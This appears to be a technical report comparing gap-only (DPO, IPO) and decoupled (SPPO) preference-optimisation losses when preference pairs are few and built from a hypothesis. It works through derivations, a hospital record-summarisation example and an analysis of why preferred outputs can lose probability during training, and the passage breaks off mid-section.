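# Gap-only and decoupled preference losses (DPO and SPPO) when preference pairs are few and built from a hypothesis

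## Preference pairs, trusted outputs and the quantities a loss controls

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between outputs. Each prompt in the training data comes with a pair of outputs, one marked as better than the other. A loss function converts the pair into a number, which training lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the best known of these losses. DPO is a gap-only loss because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two outputs' log-probabilities. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPPO, a decoupled loss that has a separate target for each output.

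The distinction matters to someone who has only a few hundred pairs, is unsure of some of the labels, and trusts some of the outputs, such as answers written by an expert. A loss that constrains only the gap between the two outputs' probabilities allows both probabilities to fall, even when one of the outputs is the expert's answer.

### The log-probability of an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates text by drawing one token after another. The same numbers yield the probability of a complete output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, writes it as a product with one factor per token:

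P(output | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an output of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1. The probability of a 150-token summary is too small to work with easily, so practitioners take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token output is about −2.3, in units called nats. If the typical token in the summary has a probability of 0.45, the summary's log-probability is about −120 nats.

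A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely output. Long outputs have low values because their log-probability is a sum over many tokens, so the raw value doesn't measure quality. Differences are easier to interpret, since a rise of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, a rise of 3 nats by about 20, and a rise of 5 nats by almost 150.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of this quantity. A developer collects prompts with good outputs and trains the model to raise the log-probability of those outputs, so the loss is the negative log-probability. Lambert explains that pretraining uses the same loss but different data and settings. In fine-tuning, the loss excludes prompt tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them, and the learning rate is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

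Supervised fine-tuning is an obvious method to try when a trusted output is available, because training on a text makes it more likely. But it treats every example as something to imitate, so the data can't show what the model should avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred output and a dispreferred output. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two outputs "chosen" and "rejected", or "winning" and "losing". In the usual procedure, which Rafailov and colleagues describe, a fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer.

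A preference label records only which of two outputs the labeller preferred. Both outputs may be good, or both may be bad, so the label does not specify whether either one should become more or less likely. How each output's probability changes in training depends on the loss, the model and the rest of the data.

The reference model is the starting point for measuring whether an output has become more or less likely. It is a frozen copy of the model, which the developer normally saves after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. It originally served as a restraint in the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score outputs and then train the language model to score well. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising departures from the reference model in that setting. The reward model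 is accurate only on texts like those it was trained on, and an unrestrained language model tends to lose its variety and settle on a few high-scoring answers. DPO has no separate reward model, but it keeps the reference model in its loss.

Where no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Rafailov and colleagues create one by first training on the preferred outputs in the data. This raises the probability of those outputs before the measurement starts.

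A trusted output is a text that someone believes to be good for reasons independent of the preference pair, for instance because a specialist wrote it. Speech recognition researchers call the correct text of a recording the "reference transcript", which is a trusted output and is unrelated to the reference model. A trusted output is not always the preferred one, because preference comes from the pair's label, which can mark the trusted output as rejected.

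### Log-ratios, a, b and the gap

The log-ratio of an output is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. It starts at zero. A positive value means that the output has become more likely since training began, a negative value that it has become less likely. Wu and colleagues multiply it by a positive constant, beta, and give the results short names:

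a = beta × (log-ratio of the preferred output)

b = beta × (log-ratio of the dispreferred output)

gap = a − b

Many papers call a and b "implicit rewards" because of their role in the derivation of DPO. Beta converts log-ratios, measured in nats, into the units of the loss. Wu and colleagues mostly write eta for the inverse of beta. If beta is 0.1, eta is 10, and a value of 1/2 for a corresponds to a log-ratio of eta/2, or 5 nats. Their algorithm lists eta as a "learning rate", but it is the step size of the theoretical update from which they derive SPPO, and is separate from the optimiser's learning rate.

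Suppose beta is 0.1 and two training runs start from the same reference model and use the same pair. The figures are made up.

| | Reference model | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred output (nats) | −120 | −117 | −124 |
| Log-probability of the dispreferred output (nats) | −80 | −87 | −94 |
| a | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| b | 0 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Gap | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

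Run 1 has made the preferred output about 20 times more likely, while Run 2 has made it about 55 times less likely. The gap is 1.0 in both runs, so any gap-only loss has the same value for both. SPPO distinguishes them because it has separate targets for a and b.

The table also shows that a healthy gap doesn't guarantee that the preferred output is the more probable one. In both runs the dispreferred output is still far more probable, at −87 against −117 nats and at −94 against −124. Log-ratios measure change, so the gap can grow for a long time before the order of the two outputs reverses, if it ever does. In run 2, both outputs have also lost probability. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs for a prompt add up to one, that probability must have gone to other, unlabelled outputs.

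A 55-fold fall in the probability of a trusted summary matters little in itself. The probability was e^−120 to begin with, so the model was never going to produce that exact summary, and a fall of 4 nats spread over 150 tokens is less than 3 per cent per token. The log-ratio of a trusted output is useful mainly as an indicator of whether training is moving the model towards or away from that way of writing. The indicator is imperfect, but computing it takes almost no effort, unlike having a panel of experts read fresh outputs.

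### Few pairs, and pairs that come from a rule

Most published preference training is done at a scale that a small project cannot match. Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current model generated several outputs, and a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters compared them with one another. Averaging each output's comparisons estimates its win rate, the probability that it is preferred to a random output of the current model for the same prompt. A win rate describes a single output, so it can justify a separate target for that output.

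Sparse supervision means having few pairs in all, and usually just one for each prompt. With no other comparisons to average, a single pair shows which text won but not how either would fare against the model's ordinary outputs. Wu and colleagues single out this situation as the one in which the loss guarantees only that the gap will grow, not that a will rise and b will fall. They give this as a reason to prefer SPPO, but they argue from the form of the losses and cite earlier work on DPO, and their own experiments did not use sparse data.

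Small collections of pairs are also often labeled without any judge comparing the two outputs. Someone had an idea about what makes an output better, wrote or selected texts that differ in that respect, and labeled them according to that idea. We call such a pair a "hypothesis-built pair". The literature doesn't use this term, though the practice is fairly common.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, built pairs of this sort for speech recognition. Their system is a language model that transcribes a recording, using the text of the preceding utterances as context. They ran it on its own training recordings and kept the utterances on which its word error rate exceeded 20 per cent. For each one, they used the correct transcript as the preferred output and the model's faulty transcript as the dispreferred one. They then trained with DPO, using a beta of 0.1 and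 the fine-tuned model as the reference model.

In Guo and colleagues' main configuration, DPO reduced the error rate on test recordings from 5.47 to 5.17 per cent, whereas a further round of supervised fine-tuning on the same difficult utterances raised it to 6.10 per cent. Imitating a trusted text is therefore not necessarily the safe choice. The comparison somewhat favours DPO, however, because its figure was obtained after scaling the weights learned with DPO down to a quarter of their trained strength. This scaling was needed even though the rule behind the labels was very sound. At five-eighths of full strength, the error rate was above 50 per cent, which Guo and colleagues attributed to over-optimisation of the preference signal.

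*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a rule about the model's conduct to decide which output was preferred. It studied models that can call tools, meaning external functions such as a search engine or a calculator, and that sometimes invent a tool when the right one is missing. When the necessary tool was absent, the preferred output said so, and the dispreferred output made up a tool call and its result. Yin and colleagues expected that a model trained only on such pairs might become timid, so they added pairs in which the tool was present, the preferred output used it correctly and the dispreferred output refused unnecessarily.

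DPO on these pairs reduced the rate of invented tool use from 90.2 to 55.8 per cent when the model had no tools, and from 100 to 71.4 per cent when it had only an irrelevant one. A plain instruction in the prompt had achieved almost nothing. But the model's score on tasks that do require tools also dropped, from 0.45 to 0.34, despite the pairs meant to prevent this. Few people would dispute the individual labels, and the loss curve alone would not have revealed the drop.

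These two cases differ in how trustworthy the rule is. A transcript can be checked against the recording. Preferring an honest refusal to a fabricated result is a judgement about conduct, though an easy one. Other rules, such as those about tone or the right amount of detail, are less certain conjectures, and the person who builds the pairs would admit that such a rule may be wrong for some pairs.

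### A running example

We will compare the losses using an invented example. A hospital has a language model that summarises medical records. The team responsible for it has 200 preference pairs, each for a different record, and the pairs are of two types.

In type A, the preferred output is a summary by a clinician who knew the patient, and the dispreferred output is the model's own draft. This resembles the transcription case. The team has good reason for this label because the drafts leave out medication changes and occasionally get a date wrong.

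In type B pairs, the preferred output is a clinician's summary that has been edited to state the uncertainty in the record, with nearly all of the wording left unchanged. For example, "admitted with pneumonia" becomes "admitted with probable pneumonia; chest film inconclusive". The dispreferred output is the original summary. No one has asked doctors which version they prefer, so the label is based on the team's conjecture that summaries are better when they state their uncertainty.

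The clinician's summary is the trusted output in both types of pair, but it is preferred in type A and dispreferred in type B. If the conjecture is right, the correct order for any record is the edited summary, then the clinician's, then the draft, with a large gap between the last two. No single pair shows this full order. A type B pair alone looks the same as a pair whose dispreferred summary is worthless, even though the team would be very happy if the model wrote summaries half as good as the clinician's.

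The team wants the model to learn to state uncertainty without moving away from the way clinicians write, especially when the training relies on a conjecture that may be wrong. It therefore needs a loss that trains the model on the conjecture without making the clinician's summary less likely.

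## What DPO and SPPO each ask of a pair

DPO and SPPO start from the same trade-off between producing better outputs and staying close to the reference model. The optimal solution contains a normalising constant that nobody can compute for a language model. DPO cancels this constant by subtracting one output's equation from the other's, which leaves only the gap between them. SPPO replaces the constant with a fixed value, so it keeps a separate equation for each output.

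### How DPO arrives at the gap

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with a reward r(y), a number that is higher for better outputs y. For any one prompt, the aim is to find the model p that maximises

average r(y) − beta × KL(p, p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, and the average is over outputs that p generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average log-ratio of those outputs. It is zero if p equals p_ref and positive otherwise, so beta sets how strongly p is penalized for differing from p_ref.

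The best model has a simple form:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) over every output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check that p* maximises the objective by solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes beta × log Z − beta × KL(p, p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p*.

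Summing over every possible text is hopeless, so Rafailov and colleagues turn the equation round and express the reward through the model:

r(y) = beta × log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + beta × log Z

The first term is beta times the log-ratio, which is a for the preferred output and b for the dispreferred one. The second term is the same for both, because Z depends only on the prompt.

The derivation still needs a link between rewards and labels. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

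P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95 per cent. Since only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, beta × log Z drops out, and the probability of the observed label is σ(a − b). Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, so the loss for one pair is

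DPO loss = −log σ(a − b)

This loss pushes a up and b down with equal force, σ(b − a). That force is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 when a − b is 1, and less than 0.01 when a − b is 5. Because both outputs share parameters, an update may not move a and b by equal amounts in opposite directions.

### When gaps are enough to fix every probability

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model. This doesn't show that losing the constant is harmless when the training set has one pair per prompt, because the proof concerns rewards for all possible outputs and each pair covers only two of them.

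A toy version of the hospital example shows the difference. Suppose a record has only three possible summaries, beta is 1, and the correct gap is log 2 between the edited summary and the clinician's, and log 3 between the clinician's and the draft.

| | Edited summary | Clinician's summary | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Only solution if both gaps are known | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
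| One solution if only the first gap is known | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Another solution if only the first gap is known | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

If both gaps are known, the factors by which the three probabilities changed must be in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, and only one set of probabilities that fits this ratio adds up to one. In that set, the clinician's summary becomes slightly more likely. With only the type B pair, the team has one equation for two unknowns, a and b. The last row satisfies that equation exactly, even though the edited summary has become five times less likely, the clinician's has become ten times less likely, and the model now produces the draft 93 per cent of the time.

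*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves the favourable case in general for IPO, a gap-only loss with a squared error. The proof treats the loss as a function of the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. This function is bowl-shaped, except that it stays flat when every logit rises by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change any probability, so only one set of probabilities minimises the loss. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover every output the reference model can produce.

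The failure with partial comparisons has a name, "likelihood underdetermination", from Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both outputs in a pair leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They locate the cause by splitting the loss into a part that uses the labels and a part that restrains the model. For a single pair, the split comes down to

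−log σ(a − b) = −a/2 + b/2 + R(a − b) + log 2

The first two terms reward a high a and a low b. R is zero when the gap is zero and grows as the gap widens in either direction. In the full theoretical loss, R applies to every possible pair of outputs, labelled or not, and reaches zero only if the model is identical to the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes R only on the labelled pairs, where it limits the gap between the two outputs but doesn't stop both from rising or falling by the same amount.

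Because R doesn't need labels, Guo, Li and Chen propose applying it to all outputs. They show that at the resulting optimum, if one exists, the probabilities of all unlabelled outputs change by the same factor, while a preferred output's probability changes by a larger factor and a dispreferred output's by a smaller one. With a single labelled pair, the preferred output must therefore become more likely. If it became less likely, every other output would too, and the probabilities would sum to less than one. Nobody can enumerate all texts, so their method, PRO, approximates R. The analysis suggests that DPO's problem comes from applying R to too few outputs, not from comparing outputs.

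### Gaps with and without a finite target

DPO has a second weakness. If a pair's label is treated as certain, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Azar and colleagues give the example of an output that people would prefer 80 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the right gap is about 1.39. But with only three labels, all three would favour the better output about half the time, and the estimated preference would then be 100 per cent. In that case the loss is lowest when the dispreferred output has zero probability, whatever the value of beta. With one label per prompt, every estimated preference is 100 per cent.

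Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that DPO maximises. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, and on that scale an improvement from 99 to 99.6 per cent counts for as much as one from 50 to 73 per cent. IPO instead maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed one. Its closed-form solution has the same form as before, but with an output's win rate replacing the reward and tau replacing beta. Subtracting one output's equation from the other's, as in DPO, again cancels Z. The difference between the two log-ratios then equals the difference between the two win rates, divided by tau.

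In practice the win rates are unknown and only the label is available. Each pair enters the loss in both orders, once with a target of 1/tau and once with a target of 0, and the two squared errors together are smallest halfway between. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) accordingly gives the loss as the squared distance of the log-ratio difference from 1/(2 × tau). If beta is set to twice tau, that is

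IPO loss = (a − b − 1)²

IPO therefore has a finite target, but the target is still a gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits how far the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities moves from its starting value, but not how far either probability moves.

### How SPPO arrives at two targets

The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a single score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that human choices are sometimes inconsistent in this way, and work directly with the probability that one output beats another.

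SPPO is based on a game between two language models. Both models answer the same prompt, a judge picks one answer, and each model's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. The payoffs add up to one. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game is a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

To approach the equilibrium, Wu and colleagues use an update rule from work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1999. In each round the current model plays against itself, and outputs gain or lose probability according to their win rates:

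p_next(y) = p_now(y) × exp(eta × win rate of y) / Z

This is the formula for p* again. The win rate has taken the place of the reward, 1/eta the place of beta, and the current model the place of the reference model. Taking logarithms gives

log-ratio of y = eta × (win rate of y) − log Z

At this point DPO and IPO would subtract the equation for a second output. Wu and colleagues keep the equation for each output and train the model to reduce the squared difference between its two sides. For that they need a value for log Z, and they use eta/2. If each comparison between two outputs is equally likely to go either way, log Z approaches eta/2 as the number of outputs grows. The loss for one output becomes

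(log-ratio of y − eta × (win rate of y − 1/2))²

An output should become more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons, become less likely if it wins fewer than half, and keep its probability if it wins exactly half. But the labels determine only the difference between two outputs' targets. The targets' overall level comes from the assumed value of Z, so if that value is wrong, both targets are too high or both are too low.

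Wu and colleagues also prove that the average of the models from successive rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that every round solves the regression exactly, using the true value of log Z and fresh outputs from the current model. A hospital team that trains once on 200 fixed pairs can still use the loss, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the team doesn't meet these assumptions.

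*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same exponential update and squared error, and works with any reward, including a win rate. Z is the same for two outputs to one prompt, so it cancels when *REBEL* fits the difference between their log-ratios to eta times the difference between their rewards. If the fit is exact for every pair of outputs, the log-ratios can be off only by a shared constant, and the requirement that the model's probabilities sum to one fixes that constant. This gives the exact update without any guess about Z. With only one pair per prompt, that requirement no longer fixes the constant, and the same is true of DPO.

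SPPO is decoupled because Wu and colleagues assume a value for Z instead of cancelling it. A squared error or an origin in game theory doesn't by itself make a loss decoupled, since REBEL's loss is (a − b − 1)², the same as IPO's, when its rewards are win rates of 1 and 0.

### SPPO as IPO plus a second term

For a single pair with a certain label, Wu and colleagues set the preferred output's win rate to 1 and the dispreferred output's to 0. The targets are then eta/2 and −eta/2 nats, or 1/2 and −1/2 for a and b. The three losses are:

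- DPO: −log σ(a − b)
- IPO: (a − b − 1)²
- SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

SPPO looks quite different from IPO in this form, but a line of algebra connects them. For any two numbers u and v, u² + v² equals half of (u − v)² plus half of (u + v)². Let u be a − 1/2 and v be b + 1/2. Then u − v is a − b − 1, and u + v is a + b, so

SPPO loss = 1/2 × (a − b − 1)² + 1/2 × (a + b)²

The first term is half the IPO loss. The second term, which is all that decoupling adds, is lowest when a and b sum to zero, so that any rise in one log-ratio comes with an equal fall in the other.

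Its effect is clearest for two models with the same gap. The nats in the table assume that beta is 0.1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −2 |
| b | −0.5 | −3 |
| Log-ratio of the preferred output | +5 nats | −20 nats |
| Gap | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | −5 |
| DPO loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| IPO loss | 0 | 0 |
| SPPO loss | 0 | 12.5 |

Model 2 has made the preferred output about 500 million times less likely. For a 150-token summary, this means the probability of a typical token has fallen by about 12 per cent, which suggests a real change in how the model writes. IPO training would stop, since its loss is already zero. DPO would keep widening the gap, as strongly as in model 1. SPPO would raise the probability of both outputs, including the dispreferred one, because −3 is well below that output's target of −1/2.

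At the start of training, though, a and b are both zero, so their sum is zero and SPPO's second term has zero gradient. Each of the three losses then pushes a up as hard as it pushes b down, and they differ only in the size of the push. This holds for every pair in the data, so a first step of plain gradient descent moves the model in the same direction under all three. SPPO can correct a fall in the preferred output's probability once the sum has moved away from zero, but it doesn't prevent the first step of that fall.

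The second term also matters when the model can't easily separate the two outputs. In the hospital's type B pairs, the edited and the original summary share nearly all their wording, so their log-ratios tend to move together. If they moved exactly together, the gap would stay at zero, and the DPO and IPO losses would be the same whatever value the log-ratios shared. The SPPO loss would be lowest with both outputs at their original probabilities.

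That gives the clinician's summary some protection, but if the model does learn to tell the two versions apart, SPPO's target for the summary in a type B pair is −1/2. With a beta of 0.1, meeting that target makes the summary about 150 times less likely. Unlike DPO, SPPO limits how far the summary's probability should fall, but the loss raises only the output labeled as preferred, which in a type B pair is not the clinician's summary.

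### Separating decoupling from a finite target

Switching from DPO to SPPO changes two properties at once. SPPO has a separate term for each output, and it has a finite target where DPO has none. KTO, which Wu and colleagues discuss in a simplified form, has a separate term for each output but no finite target.

| | Finite target | Unbounded target |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-only | IPO and REBEL: a gap of 1 | DPO: a gap as large as possible |
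| Decoupled | SPPO: a at 1/2, b at −1/2 | KTO (simplified): a as high and b as low as possible |

A finite target has benefits even without decoupling. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes IPO's advantage over DPO to the bounded preferences that IPO optimises, since DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty for leaving the reference model. IPO has no decoupling, so if SPPO outperforms DPO in an experiment, some or all of the improvement may come from the finite target, and the experiment alone can't show how much.

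SPPO is easier to compare with IPO at the same beta than with DPO. Both SPPO and IPO use a squared error with a target gap of 1, and apart from a factor of one half, they differ only in SPPO's additional term, which holds the sum at zero. IPO should therefore be among the hospital team's candidates, even if the choice seems to be between DPO and SPPO.

### The argument from scarce pairs

Wu and colleagues argue for separate targets for the preferred and dispreferred outputs when there is only one pair per prompt, because a gap-only loss guarantees only a wider gap. They cite 2024 work by Pal and colleagues in which DPO lowered the probability of the dispreferred output and barely changed that of the preferred one.

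Their argument is correct about where the losses are lowest, and it follows from the two models in the table above. But it depends on having few outputs to compare for each prompt, rather than few prompts. With one pair per prompt, the level of a and b for each prompt is just as free in a dataset of 60,000 prompts as in one of 200. More prompts may still help indirectly, because they all train the same parameters, but we can't tell from the form of the loss whether they do.

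In their experiments, Wu and colleagues generated five outputs per prompt but trained on only the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring, so that the comparison with DPO and IPO would be fair. The DPO and IPO runs therefore also had one pair per prompt, while SPPO had the same two texts plus an estimate of each one's win rate against all five. Without such an estimate, using SPPO's targets of 1/2 and −1/2 means assuming that the preferred output would beat everything the model writes and that the dispreferred output would lose to everything. The assumption about the dispreferred output is false for a type B pair, because the clinician's summary would beat most of the model's drafts.

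SPPO does not guarantee that a will rise. Its loss is lowest when a has risen, but a language model has to fit all the pairs with one set of parameters, and training may stop well before it reaches the minimum. Unlike DPO, SPPO pushes a back towards its target whenever the preferred output's probability has fallen.

### The claim that SPPO is the same as DPO

Gaikwad (2026), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, concludes that DPO and SPPO train a model towards the same thing. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper introduces Opal, an algorithm that reduces preference losses to a standard form and counts two losses as equivalent if their standard forms match. Ten of the 33 methods examined, including DPO and SPPO, had the same form. If this were right for SPPO as Wu and colleagues published it, the decoupling would be only apparent.

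Opal covers losses that depend on a margin, the difference between the scores of two outputs. A method may add a term to each output's score, multiply the margin by a weight that depends only on the prompt, and apply a monotone function to the result. Gaikwad calls two losses equivalent if they lead to the same ordering of outputs and the same optimal choices between them. In the worked example for SPPO, Gaikwad gives the margin "after simplification" as a − b, in this report's notation, and notes that DPO has the same margin. The example doesn't include SPPO's two squared terms.

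Someone who cares only about which of two outputs ranks higher could reasonably call DPO and SPPO equivalent under some conditions. Both methods can use beta times the log-ratio as an output's score, so for any one trained model they rank the outputs identically. Their ideal solutions can also agree on the ranking. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data compare all outputs, an output with a higher reward also has a higher win rate. The exact solutions of DPO and of the update behind SPPO then put the log-ratios in the same order, though not at the same values.

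The published SPPO loss is not a function of the margin. Models 1 and 2 both have a margin of 1, so any function of the margin must give them the same value. DPO gives both a loss of 0.31, while SPPO gives 0 for one and 12.5 for the other. Applying a weight or a monotone function to the margin cannot reproduce this difference, because the margin is the same for both models.

DPO and SPPO can also push the model in opposite directions. Gaikwad argues that the gradients of equivalent objectives have the same sign everywhere, but at a = −2 and b = −3, DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred output and SPPO raises it.

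Opal's own rules suggest classifying SPPO differently. Gaikwad places policy-gradient methods outside the algorithm's scope because they weight each output independently and don't depend on a margin between two outputs. SPPO's loss also treats the outputs separately, and Wu and colleagues describe the method as a variant of policy gradient. Opal also assigns IPO a different standard form from DPO, even though IPO depends only on the gap. Since SPPO adds to an IPO term another term that can't be written as a function of the gap, it is hard to see how SPPO could be closer to DPO than IPO is.

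Gaikwad also cautions that equivalence applies to objectives defined over a whole population of comparisons, and that equivalent methods can still differ in their training dynamics and on finite samples. A project with one uncertain pair per prompt is very far from that setting.

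## Why the preferred output can become less likely, and how to test for it first

DPO pushes the probability of the preferred output up as hard as it pushes that of the dispreferred output down, yet the preferred output often ends training less likely than it began. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred outputs.

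A gap-only loss allows the preferred output to become less likely. This is common because the preferred and rejected outputs depend on the same parameters. Researchers worked out most of this explanation in 2024. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 showed that the size of the fall varies widely between models, and that it can begin partway through a run.

### How lowering one output lowers the other

An output's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model, giving how fast the output's log-probability rises as that parameter rises. A small DPO step moves the parameters along the preferred output's gradient and against the dispreferred output's gradient. The effect on either output is roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that step. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the two changes and called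 the result gradient entanglement:

change in the preferred output's log-probability ≈ C × (N_pref − S)

change in the dispreferred output's log-probability ≈ C × (S − N_dis)

N_pref and N_dis are the squared norms of the two gradients. S is the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when the outputs share much of their gradient. C is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, beta and the current gap.

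If S is zero or negative, the preferred output becomes more likely and the dispreferred output less likely, as intended. If S exceeds N_pref, both become less likely, and the dispreferred output falls further. The gap changes by C × (N_pref + N_dis − 2S), which is C times the squared norm of the difference between the gradients and so is never negative. The loss therefore improves with each small step even while the preferred output is losing probability. If S exceeds N_dis, both outputs become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred output had the larger gradient, which makes the two outputs more likely to fall together than to rise together.

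The gradients of two outputs align largely because the outputs share words. To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained a very small model, GPT-2 small, to label the sentiment of short statements. The preferred output gave the correct label and the dispreferred output gave the opposite one. When each output was a single word, the preferred output's log-probability rose. It fell when both outputs continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The two gradients pointed in opposing directions at the word that differed, but were closely aligned, in places almost parallel, at the identical words.

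The shared words lose probability because DPO pushes them down in the dispreferred output more strongly than it pushes them up in the preferred one. A token's gradient is larger when the model gives the token a lower probability, so this happens when the shared words are less likely after the wrong label than after the right one. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, using an assumption from Pal and colleagues, and show that the total fall grows with the length of the shared ending. Words before the difference have the same context in both outputs, so the pushes on them cancel.

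The hospital's type B pairs have this structure, but the assumption may not hold for them. A model that has seen mostly plain statements could assign the later words a higher probability after the plain version than after the hedged one. The upward push would then be stronger, and the probabilities of both summaries would rise. The team needs the gradients to know whether these probabilities will rise or fall.

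### Two outputs in a linear model

A small model shows how the three losses handle the same entangled pair. Suppose that a and b respond linearly to the parameters. The squared norms of their gradients are 1 for the preferred output and 4 for the dispreferred one, and the inner product is 1.5. If a loss pushes a with force A and b with force B, where a positive force is upward, then

rate of change of a = A + 1.5 × B

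rate of change of b = 1.5 × A + 4 × B

Under DPO, B is always −A, so a changes at a rate of −0.5 × A, b at −2.5 × A, and the gap at 2 × A. Whatever the size of the force, a equals minus a quarter of the gap. When the gap reaches 4, a is −1 and b is −5. With a beta of 0.1, the preferred output has then lost 10 nats of log-probability. IPO keeps the same ratio between a and the gap but stops at a gap of 1, where a is −0.25.

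SPPO's forces are A = 1 − 2a and B = −1 − 2b. They start at 1 and −1, so a and b set off in the same direction as under DPO. As b approaches its target of −1/2, the downward force on it weakens, and the upward force on a grows slightly because a has fallen. At the turning point the forces are 1.04 and −0.69. Since 1.5 × 0.69 is 1.04, the two effects on a cancel, and from then on a rises. The full solution is

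a(t) = 0.5 + 0.104 × e^(−9.24t) − 0.604 × e^(−0.757t)

b(t) = −0.5 + 0.25 × e^(−9.24t) + 0.25 × e^(−0.757t)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, for small steps.

| | a | b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, when the gap reaches 4 | −1 | −5 | 4 |
| IPO, at the end | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1 |
| SPPO, at its lowest a (t = 0.09) | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| SPPO, when a is back at zero (t = 0.21) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
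| SPPO, at the end | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

IPO's finite target limits the fall, and SPPO's separate targets reverse it. Neither loss prevents it from starting.

The reversal takes longer when the outputs are more alike. With an inner product of 1.9 instead of 1.5, SPPO lowers a to −0.07 and takes more than five times as long to bring it back to zero, at t = 1.16. A run that stopped before then would leave the preferred output less likely than it was at the start.

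At an inner product of 2, the largest possible with these norms, the gradients are parallel and b is always twice a, so no parameters can reach SPPO's targets of a = 1/2 and b = −1/2. SPPO's loss is instead smallest at a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The preferred output never recovers, although it falls much less than under IPO, which ends with a at −1, or under DPO, which lowers a without limit. Decoupling therefore reverses the initial fall only if training lasts long enough and the parameters can reach the targets.

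Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim for SPPO. In their general condition, the preferred output falls only if S exceeds N_pref times the ratio of the upward force to the downward force. They give SPPO a ratio above 1, which would make a fall less likely than under DPO from the first step. But their formula uses the outputs' log-probabilities, whereas the loss Wu and colleagues published uses log-ratios. With log-ratios, the force ratio is (1/2 − a) / (1/2 + b), which is 1 at the start and exceeds 1 only when a + b is below zero.

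Their experiment supports the later part of the path. They trained the language model Mistral 7B on the summarisation dataset TL;DR with nine losses. DPO tended to make both outputs less likely, while SPPO made the preferred output more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Those runs lasted several thousand steps. The hospital team's 200 pairs, in batches of four, give only 50 steps per pass through the data, so a short run with a low learning rate could easily end during the dip.

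### Which pairs cause the fall

The first explanation was that the two outputs in each pair were too similar. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in 2024 that DPO makes the preferred output less likely when the edit distance between the outputs (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) is small. Other explanations at the time were limited model capacity, the large number of training examples, or the earlier round of supervised fine-tuning.

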